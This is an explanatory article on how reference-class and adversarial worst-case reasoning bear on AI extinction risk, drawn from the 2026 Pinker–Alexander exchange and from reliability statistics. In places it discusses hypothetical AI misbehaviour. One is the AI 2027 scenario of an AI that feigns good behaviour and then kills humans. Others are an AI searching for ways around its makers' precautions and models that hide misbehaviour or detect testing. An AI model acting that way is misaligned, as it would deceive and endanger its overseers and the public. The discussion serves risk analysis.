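# Reference-class reasoning and adversarial worst-case reasoning in disagreements about AI risk

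## What are the two ways of reasoning about AI risk?

Reference-class reasoning and adversarial worst-case reasoning are two ways of judging how dangerous something new is. Reference-class reasoning estimates the chance of an event from the record of similar cases, such as how often earlier fears about a technology came true. Adversarial worst-case reasoning judges a system by the worst outcome a capable opponent could bring about, regardless of how the system normally behaves. Insurers rely on the first method and computer security engineers on the second. People use both in disagreements about artificial intelligence, where the feared outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No such catastrophe has ever happened, which some people find reassuring. Others give this little weight because a sufficiently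 capable machine might look for ways around its makers' precautions.

### The Pinker–Alexander exchange

In the autumn of 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in public about whether AI could kill everyone. In early September Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, had already written that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that the fear was sincere but rejected the forecast. Estimates like Hubinger's are called P(doom), short for "probability of doom", and the economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks them as made-up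 numbers. Other critics suspected the companies of stoking fear for profit. In reply, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

On September 20 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy and reward zingers. He was warm towards Alexander but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the thought experiment in which an AI uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. Alexander answered Pinker's arguments on October 6, and Pinker returned to them at much greater length on November 23.

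Pinker's central argument is that doom scenarios wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI and ends in omniscience. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and poor at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also questions whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Shermer (2026) puts this point first when introducing an interview with Pinker in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. Pinker also makes the practical argument that AI runs on chips and electricity that people make. He counts this dependence as insurance against disaster, according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in which he awards points to both men in Ayn Rand's voice. Robbins also highlights "moods with decimal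 points", Pinker's phrase for numerical estimates of extinction risk.

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) includes an earlier statement in which Pinker complains that discussions of AI as an existential threat are detached from the history of technology and other sources of knowledge, and pile one dubious assumption on another. His book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) also warns that a steady "drumbeat of doom" may lead people to give up on the future. Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that the outlook was grim and that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes the passage and calls the phrase about the drumbeat misleading. Either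 way, the argument concerns the effects of predicting a catastrophe and does not address how likely one is.

*An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) argues that GPT-6, OpenAI's current generation of language models, is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so at or just below the human level. He denies that this argument requires intelligence to be a mysterious fluid. Psychologists find a general factor of ability in people, rats and other primates, meaning that an individual who does well at one mental task tends to do well at others. AI models show a similar pattern across generations, since the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.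 Alexander also criticizes Pinker for his past predictions about language models.

Greater intelligence alone would not make a machine dangerous. In Robbins' summary, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended, which is usually called being misaligned, and that its need for human-made chips offers little protection because people will hand power over to it. In one version of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in April 2025, a superintelligent AI behaves well until its makers believe they have solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims its developers intend. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills humans with biological weapons once they get in its way. Pinker opens his November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), with this scene. He reports that Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction by AI range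 from one in five to one in three.

The two men agree more on policy than on probability. Robbins interprets both as believing that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. However, Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as the alternative if alignment research falls short.

### The basic terms

When Pinker appeals to the history of technology, he is using a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their outcomes can be used to predict it. If a homeowner estimates how long a new kitchen will take by asking ten neighbours about theirs, those ten kitchens are the reference class. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within the class, so if eight of the ten kitchens ran late, the base rate of delay is 80%. Reference-class reasoning, often called the outside view, uses that rate as the forecast for the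 new case, or at least as the starting point. The *inside view* is a forecast based on the particular details and causes of the case at hand, such as the homeowner's estimate from adding up the days for the plumbing, the tiling and the painting.

Writers on AI have used the terms "inside view" and "outside view" for years, sometimes loosely. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, replies to a sceptical talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. It addresses the "inside-view arguments", those about whether the core idea is right, separately from the structure of the debate. MIRI also attributes to Cegłowski a concern that worrying about AI looks problematic from the outside view, a phrase that here covers more than a count of past cases.

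An *adversary* is anything that searches for inputs or actions that make a system fail, such as the AI that bides its time in *AI 2027* or a thief who tries every car door on a street. It can be a person, an AI system or a selection process, and it need not want anything. If a farmer sprays the same weedkiller every year, selection fills the field with weeds that can survive it.

A *threat model* is an explicit statement of who the adversary is, what it wants and what it can do. For example, a cyclist might buy a lock to stop a passing thief with bolt cutters, and accept that a gang with a van would still get the bicycle. The *security mindset* is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail and which assumptions its safety rests on. A parent with this habit fits a stair gate and then looks for anything the toddler could climb on.

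In adversarial worst-case reasoning, the analyst sets a threat model, which limits what the adversary can do, and judges the system by the worst result the adversary could cause within those limits. The analyst ignores how often the bad action would occur by chance, because an adversary that can find that action will choose it. The limits matter because an adversary with unlimited powers could defeat any lock, stair gate or AI system.

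### The two inferences

In its reassuring form, the argument from past cases has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Cases like this have nearly always ended without catastrophe.
2. AI is such a case. *(the disputed premise)*
3. So a catastrophe from AI is unlikely.

The premises make the conclusion probable rather than certain, assuming that nothing else we know about AI sets it apart from the other members of the class. The first premise is little disputed as a description of the record, though it is less clear how much a clean record can show. The main disagreement is over the second premise. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), a blog reply to *Enlightenment Now*, argues that many mistaken predictions in the past cannot justify dismissing every such worry. *Wizards and prophets of AI*, a draft essay on the Progress Forum, gives a reason for thinking that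 AI differs from earlier challenges. Those challenges involved mastering "indifferent nature", whereas an AI may have a model of the world and be able to make plans and carry them out.

Calling the risk unlikely also doesn't settle how much effort it deserves. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses this arithmetic to explain why a fellow mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, moved into AI safety. Cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 0.001 × 8.2 billion people in expectation, or about eight million lives. Someone can accept the whole argument from the record and still think reducing the remaining risk is worth a good deal of money.

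The argument from search runs differently:

1. The system has flaws that we have not found.
2. Something capable will search for them. *(the disputed premise)*
3. So it will probably find one.

The "system" here can be an AI model, the training that produced it, or the whole set of precautions around it. The regular security updates that phones need are evidence for the first premise. People disagree about the second. A human criminal could do the searching, but in arguments about extinction the searcher is usually the AI itself, and Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over or will be any time soon. Gowers raised a related objection in a recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone. An AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us, and in January 2025 Gowers thought it unclear whether it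 had any. He now describes his old objections as mostly "layer-1" arguments, which occur to people first and have well-known rejoinders that can themselves be answered. He remains very unsure how large the risk is.

Even if we grant both premises, they imply only that the searcher finds a flaw. Getting from there to human extinction takes more steps. Marcus argues that even if a machine had both the motive and superintelligence, someone would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being, and he has never seen anyone do so with nuance.

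The disputed premises are connected. Anyone who thinks an AI will search for holes in its makers' precautions has a reason not to class it with railways and vaccines, which don't do this, while confidence that AI is an ordinary technology is a reason to doubt that it will search. This helps to explain why informed people disagree so widely. *Wizards and prophets of AI* lists Alexander at 33%, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at under 2% and the economist Tyler Cowen as holding that we just can't know. The draft locates the deepest disagreement in epistemology, meaning how well anyone understands the subject and what they can predict about it.

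### Reassuring worst cases and alarming records

The exchange between Pinker and Alexander shows that a pessimist about AI risk can argue from a reference class and an optimist can use threat modelling. Alexander, the pessimist, bases his case for smarter-than-human AI on the record of successive GPT models. Each generation has been more capable than the last, and he expects the next ones to be so too. Pinker's central argument takes the inside view, since it starts from what intelligence is and what limits it. His point about chips and electricity belongs to threat modelling because it concerns what a hostile AI could not do without human help.

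A worst-case analysis can also be reassuring. Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), which MIRI answered, begins with an example from 1945, when physicists asked before the first atomic bomb test whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. The physicists needed to know whether this reaction would sustain itself. Past explosions were a poor guide to such a hot fireball, so they calculated the answer using assumptions that favoured ignition. They found that the fire would go out because the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction supplied it.

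That analysis had a worst case but no adversary, because air does not search for weaknesses. Cryptography offers an example with an adversary. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon studied messages that two people encipher with a secret random key that is as long as the message and used only once. He proved that an eavesdropper who intercepts such a message learns nothing about its content except perhaps its length, however much computing power the eavesdropper has. The guarantee holds only within its threat model, which assumes that the key stays secret, so a spy who steals the key can read the message.

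## What does it show that a catastrophe has never happened?

A record without failures is evidence of safety. Statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is by treating the past as a series of trials, such as flights, operations or years, each of which could have ended in failure. A clean record of 20 trials supports only a modest claim about the next one. A claim like "one failure in a million" requires a clean record of at least a million trials, or good evidence of another kind.

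### Two rules for a clean record

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has always risen before. Suppose that each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, and that at the outset we regard every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A run of n successes has probability (1 − p)^n, which makes small values of p more credible than large ones. The average of p, weighted in this way, is

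∫p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Under Laplace's *rule of succession*, the chance that the next trial fails is one in ten after eight successes with no failures, and one in 100 after 98. The chance keeps falling but never reaches zero. Laplace noted that anyone who understands how the solar system works would be far more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow than the rule allows.

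The *rule of three* gives an upper limit instead of a best guess. After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To derive it, look for the rate p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n trials would be less than one in twenty.

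Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the advice for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from the new endoscopic operations. They recommend the rule when there are more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has operated 100 times without a death can rule out a death rate of 5% but not one of 2%.

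However, an upper limit is a poor substitute for an estimate because it is pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when several limits are combined. If a machine has ten parts and each has passed 300 tests, the upper limit on each part's chance of failure is 1%, and the limits add up to 10%, although it is very unlikely that all ten parts are that unreliable.

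### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttles flew 24 missions without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. The rule of succession, applied to those 24 flights, puts the chance of losing the next one at 1 in 26, or about 4%. The record was compatible with any chance of loss from near zero to an upper limit of about 12%.

NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman compares the two figures in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident. He notes that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

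Twenty-four successful flights were weak evidence about which figure was right. Such a run had a 79% chance if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have become only 56% confident in the managers' figure. The loss of Challenger, by contrast, was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers'. A single failure can outweigh a long run of successes as evidence about a claim of extreme safety.

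Earlier solid-fuel rockets provided better evidence than the 24 flights. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 of their flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not down to 1 in 1,000. This is reference-class reasoning, and it came close to the truth. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, whereas the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

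The flights had also produced warning signs. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case to a third of their radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until it eroded by a full radius, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman rejected this because the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. He compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The 24 flights without a lost Shuttle included several that could be counted as partial failures because their seals had eroded.

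The Shuttles flew 135 times before they retired in 2011, and NASA lost two of them, Challenger and Columbia, an average of one loss per 67.5 flights. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was about 39% on the engineers' figure and less than one in a million on the managers' figure.

### How long a test would have to run

Aircraft regulators require much higher reliability than the Shuttle's managers claimed. Critical equipment in passenger aircraft must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in any given critical system, and each aircraft has many of these systems.

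Meeting the requirement may be possible, but it is far harder to show that a system meets it. Suppose that software has run for t₀ hours without failing and that the engineers have no other information about it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the chance of its running for a further t hours without failure is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so software that has run without failure for any length of time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. To have an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure. The rule of three requires three times as long for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours.

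Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but not enough to make the test practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With ten copies, about as many as anyone can usually afford to test, the wait would be 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it would still be 114 years.

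Repairing faults found during testing makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then run before failing again. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures, and the ones that remain rarely cause any. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

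A good method of construction doesn't provide the missing assurance either. If a company has used the same method for ten products and all ten proved extremely reliable, the rule of succession still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will not be. Having separate teams write the same program, so that one version can outvote another, improves reliability less than its inventors hoped because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real ones.

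Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now simulate enormous amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still consider their basic message valid. With more simulated hours, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is faithful and whether the software that checks the answers is correct. They also say that how reliable we can show a system to be depends on the system and the other evidence available, and they reject the common reading that their work sets one fixed limit for every system.

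### Quiet years and prior beliefs

Most people who judge a risk have other evidence. In Bayesian statistics, that evidence can go into the *prior*, the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before looking at the new data. Laplace's rule uses a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives 1/(2n + 2) instead of 1/(n + 2), which would have put the risk of the 25th Shuttle flight at 2% instead of 4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes from such conflicts that analysts should build the information they have into the prior. It also warns that a deliberately cautious figure can lead to bad decisions when used in later calculations, and advises analysts to be "candid" rather than conservative.

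An invented example shows how this works for AI. Suppose that someone gives a 20% probability to AI being dangerous, in the sense that each year brings a 10% chance of a serious and visible incident. If AI is safe, the yearly chance is 0.1%. Five years then pass without an incident. The probability of this is 0.9^5, or 59%, if AI is dangerous, and 0.999^5, or 99.5%, if it is safe. By Bayes's theorem, the new probability of danger is

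(0.2 × 0.59) ÷ (0.2 × 0.59 + 0.8 × 0.995) ≈ 13%.

The quiet years have lowered the estimate by about a third. It would take 31 of them to bring it down to 1%.

The result is different if "dangerous" means that the danger begins only when AI passes a level of capability it has not yet reached. Five quiet years are then equally probable whether AI is dangerous or safe, so the estimate stays at 20%. If the 20% is split evenly between danger that is already present and danger that comes later, five quiet years lower the total to about 17%. The probability of present danger drops from 10% to 6%, and that of later danger rises slightly because it gains some of the probability that present danger loses.

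If AI could cause a catastrophe only above some threshold of capability, the lack of catastrophes below that threshold is weak evidence that more capable systems will be safe. But this argument can also become an excuse. Someone who raises the threshold whenever a new model turns out to be harmless holds a belief that no period without a catastrophe could weaken. A proposed threshold is worth taking seriously only if the reason for it doesn't depend on the absence of trouble so far. For example, a catastrophe might require an ability that current models lack. Those who propose a threshold should also say what they would expect to see as AI approaches it.

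### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas all assume that future trials will be like past ones. That assumption was doubtful even for a single component of the Shuttle. According to Feynman, Challenger and earlier Shuttles flew with their main engines mostly at 104% of rated power, and NASA planned to raise this to 109% for heavier payloads. At the higher setting, the turbine blades were thought to crack in about half the time, so the record of flights at 104% overstated how reliable the engines would be at 109%. Software raises the same problem, since a program may be reliable for one group of users and not for another. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers cannot test a program in one setting and calculate from the results how it will do in a different one.

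Somebody must also notice the failures and count them. Feynman's account of the turbine blades shows how a clean record can come from a change of definition. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken through, and by that standard no engine had ever failed. There was a reason for the change, since cracks seemed to grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights. But it removed from the record the events from which NASA could have learned most about the risk of a break.

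### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is misleadingly reassuring about extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Any species that studies its own past will find that it has survived, however dangerous its planet is. They call the set of disasters we could not find in our past the anthropic shadow.

Their simplest model has one possible disaster, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. It happens with probability P, and if it does, humanity survives with probability Q. Among the histories in which humans are still around to look, the share that contains an eruption is

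PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

If P is one half and Q is one tenth, the share is 1 in 11. The true chance of an eruption is then 5.5 times the chance that survivors would infer from their records. This factor is larger for more lethal disasters and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They are mainly concerned with natural hazards, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. Tegmark and Bostrom had raised a similar worry about cosmic disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005).

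The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the correction is a mistake. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we could not have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, where a deadly eruption has been possible for many generations, and Jill, who lives on Mars and was never in danger. Both know Earth's full history. Jill can treat the survival of life on Earth as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts, except that he knows he is Jack rather than Jill, and that difference has no bearing on how common deadly eruptions are. He should therefore draw the same conclusion.

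Thomas accepts the 5.5 in the formula but denies that Jack should multiply his estimate by it. Survivors on a planet with a high eruption rate would see unusually few eruptions, but long survival is itself unlikely on such a planet, and the two effects cancel. Thomas accuses his opponents of leaving out the second effect.

Some numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose that each eruption has a 90% chance of ending life, and that Jack finds one eruption in 11 generations. He compares a high rate, one eruption every two generations, with a low rate of one in 11:

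- Given that life survived, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as probable at the high rate. This is the anthropic shadow.
- Survival through all 11 generations is about 280 times as probable at the low rate.
- Taken together, the evidence favours the low rate by about 72 to 1. Jack would get the same result by ignoring the deaths altogether and treating eruptions as tosses of a biased coin.

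The choice of method can matter less than the dispute suggests. Tegmark and Bostrom used the dates at which planets form, rather than the plain record of survival, to estimate that the typical wait for a disaster that destroys whole regions of space is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas estimates 4.5 billion years from the plain record.

Thomas was not the first to object. Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) could make the argument work only by adding two assumptions that Ćirković and colleagues had not stated, one of them being that a very large number of planets have observers. Scott Alexander commented on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper. He came to distinguish the claim that the shadow follows without odd assumptions from the weaker claim that it might hold with assumptions about as odd as those in other puzzles of this kind.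 In the same thread, the economist Philip Trammell considered a case where the yearly risk of extinction is either one half or one tenth, with each equally likely at the start. After one year of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls to 36% on both of the leading theories of how to reason about one's own existence. Lukas Finnveden replied that on one of those theories it falls only to 38.5% if there is a second inhabited planet. Trammell traced this faint shadow to a separate argument about how many people will ever live.

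Thomas seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but his reply doesn't make every record of survivors good evidence. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none has died of a heart attack is weak evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose them for having survived. If the researcher had picked the ten in their youth and all had reached 100, their survival would be much stronger evidence.

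### The record of AI so far

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and four years of mass use of language models have passed without an existential catastrophe. If each year is a trial, the calculation behind the rule of three allows a yearly risk as high as 53%, and the rule of succession gives 17% for the fifth year. Counting the 1,461 days as trials instead barely changes the second figure, giving a 20% chance of a catastrophe within the next 365 days. These figures should not be used as estimates of AI risk, because they rest on a prior that treats a yearly extinction risk of 90% as no less likely than one of 1%. They do show that four years without a catastrophe can do little to move someone who already has an opinion.

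AI companies have one advantage over the aircraft engineers because they run a huge number of copies of their systems. A million copies working around the clock would accumulate a billion hours in six weeks. This gives excellent statistics on ordinary faults, such as wrong answers to a common type of question. It helps much less with catastrophes, because even one would be unacceptable and the copies will run for just as many hours in the future. After ten billion conversations without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the rate is three in ten billion per conversation. At that rate, the next ten billion conversations would bring three catastrophes on average.

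Counting from the first AI programs of the 1950s gives a longer record, and seventy years without a catastrophe would lower the upper limit to about 4% a year. However, a program that could only play draughts could not have caused a catastrophe, so its years of harmless operation were not trials. The same doubt applies to some degree to GPT-3. Pinker's appeal to the history of technology uses an even longer record, and its value depends on which cases are compared with AI.

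AI least meets the condition that future trials should resemble past ones, because companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones and give the new models more to do. Littlewood and Strigini note that trust in an ordinary machine can build up over generations if each new design changes little and improves on the weakest parts of the last. An optimist could say that AI also advances in steps, and that a growing danger would cause small accidents before a large one. Feynman's view of the Shuttle supports this, since he expected a substantial risk to produce troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of flights. If so, the small accidents deserve more attention than the absence of a large one. But Littlewood and Strigini also warn that software does not respond smoothly to change, as a beam does to increasing load. It can work perfectly on one input and fail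 on another that looks almost the same, so a large accident may happen without a small one first.

An existential catastrophe would be hard to overlook, but people might miss its warning signs, particularly if some models hide misbehaviour or recognize when someone is testing them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, says that passing a safety test may itself be evidence of deception. By Bayes's theorem, this is true only if a deceptive model is more likely to pass than a safe one. If both nearly always pass, the test fails to tell them apart. Navaie argues more broadly that a general-purpose AI system can receive an unlimited variety of inputs, so no finite set of tests can establish how often it fails.

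Independent checks would make it harder to miss a warning sign, but they appear to be rare. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. As with the absence of past catastrophes, a count of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero, so Navaie gives an upper limit of 27.8% on the share of papers that cite such a check. The sample was small and coded by one person, but even at that limit, nearly three-quarters of alignment papers would cite no such check.

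## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

Every event belongs to many reference classes, and the classes usually have different base rates. An advanced AI system is a new technology, a commercial product, the subject of predictions of doom, and perhaps a competitor more capable than we are. No new technology has wiped out humanity, but more capable competitors have driven many animal species extinct. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the *reference class problem*.

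### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn wrote about the problem in 1866, and in 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle that this advice doesn't settle. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten of the people there were boy scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 10% if we class him with the scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians.

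Reichenbach's advice rules out the 99% figure, because the scouts and the Canadians are both narrower groups than the whole crowd. But neither group contains the other, and Alfred is the only person in both, so there are no other Canadian scouts to take statistics from. Probability theory doesn't settle the choice either, because it only covers how to calculate once we have picked a class.

The numbers in this version of the puzzle are enough to show that Alfred is innocent. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten paid, so one of them must be a Canadian scout, and that can only be Alfred. None of the three base rates shows this, because each describes one group and leaves out how the groups overlap. If eleven people had paid, the numbers would not settle whether Alfred was one of them.

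Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main alternatives to defining probability as a frequency, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, have their own versions of the problem. Someone who wants a reasonable degree of belief about Alfred must still decide how much weight to give to his being a scout and how much to his being Canadian.

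Organizations that make thousands of predictions can partly escape this problem. Suppose two statistical models fit a hospital's records equally well but disagree about which patients will soon be readmitted. The hospital can collect the cases on which the models disagree, see what happened to those patients, and correct whichever model did worse. Roth and Tolbert conclude that two equally well-supported models cannot go on disagreeing about a large share of patients. This method doesn't help with a single patient or with the first arrival of superhuman AI, which is also a single case.

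### Where the method has worked

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, describes how he stumbled on the difference between the inside and outside views. In the 1970s he led a team writing a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year of weekly meetings, the members privately estimated that finishing a draft would take between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average. His own estimate a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's, because he had not connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but nobody ever used the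 book.

Kahneman does not offer this as proof that the outside view works. He calls the forecast's accuracy a fluke, and Fox's survey came from memory. He argues more generally that a plan can fail in many ways, such as through a divorce, an illness or a quarrel with a ministry, and that most of these are too unlikely to foresee individually. A record of similar projects includes the effects of all of them. He recommends starting from the base rate and adjusting for what is known about the case.

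Experiments provide better evidence. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but those who finished took 55.5 days on average. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. In another of their studies, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of schoolwork. About 71% of their remarks were about plans for the work, and only 7% were about their past experiences.

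Another experiment tested whether students would make better predictions if they paid attention to their past experience. The 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer tutorial, and the computer recorded when they finished. Students who received no special instructions predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, but they were nearly as optimistic, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. A third group also had to work out when they would finish this tutorial if they behaved as usual, and describe how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

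Linking past experience to the forecast removed the optimism but didn't make individual forecasts more accurate. In all three groups, predictions missed by an average of about two days, early or late. Buehler and colleagues also found that outside observers, who relied more on past experience, overestimated how long other people would take. Using a base rate can correct a bias in one direction, but it doesn't reduce the spread of individual errors and can introduce a new bias.

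Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the outside view into a planning procedure. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) explains it with the example of a city that wants a subway. The planners collect comparable projects, work out how far each one's costs exceeded the forecast, and compare their own project with that distribution. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives such distributions for 172 roads, 46 rail projects, and 34 bridges and tunnels. The planners then decide what risk of an overrun they can accept. If one in five past projects overran by more than 60%, for example, planners who accept a 20% risk add 60% to their budget.

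Planners first used the procedure in 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared Britain, which had adopted the procedure, with the United States, which had not. Britain beat its targeted probability of completing projects within budget by 12%, and the United States fell short by 17%. The two countries differ in other ways, and a larger budget is easier to keep to, but the result is what the procedure's supporters would expect.

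The method has also failed at times. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* describes a 23.6-billion-kroner replacement of Denmark's railway signals that missed its objectives even though the planners had used reference classes. The article attributes this to the biased efforts that go into any cost estimate. One failure is weak evidence against the procedure, since planners who accept a 20% risk of an overrun should see one in about every five projects.

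Reference classes seem to help with political questions too. In the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead, thousands of volunteers forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Some received less than an hour of training, which included advice to ask how often similar events happen. In each of four years, their forecasts were 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. The training also covered several other habits, so reference classes may explain only part of the improvement.

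All these forecasters had close precedents, usually many of them, since one thesis or railway is much like another. They could also get feedback. The students learned within weeks whether they had been right, and the volunteers usually within months. A railway takes years to build, but planners can consult dozens that others have finished.

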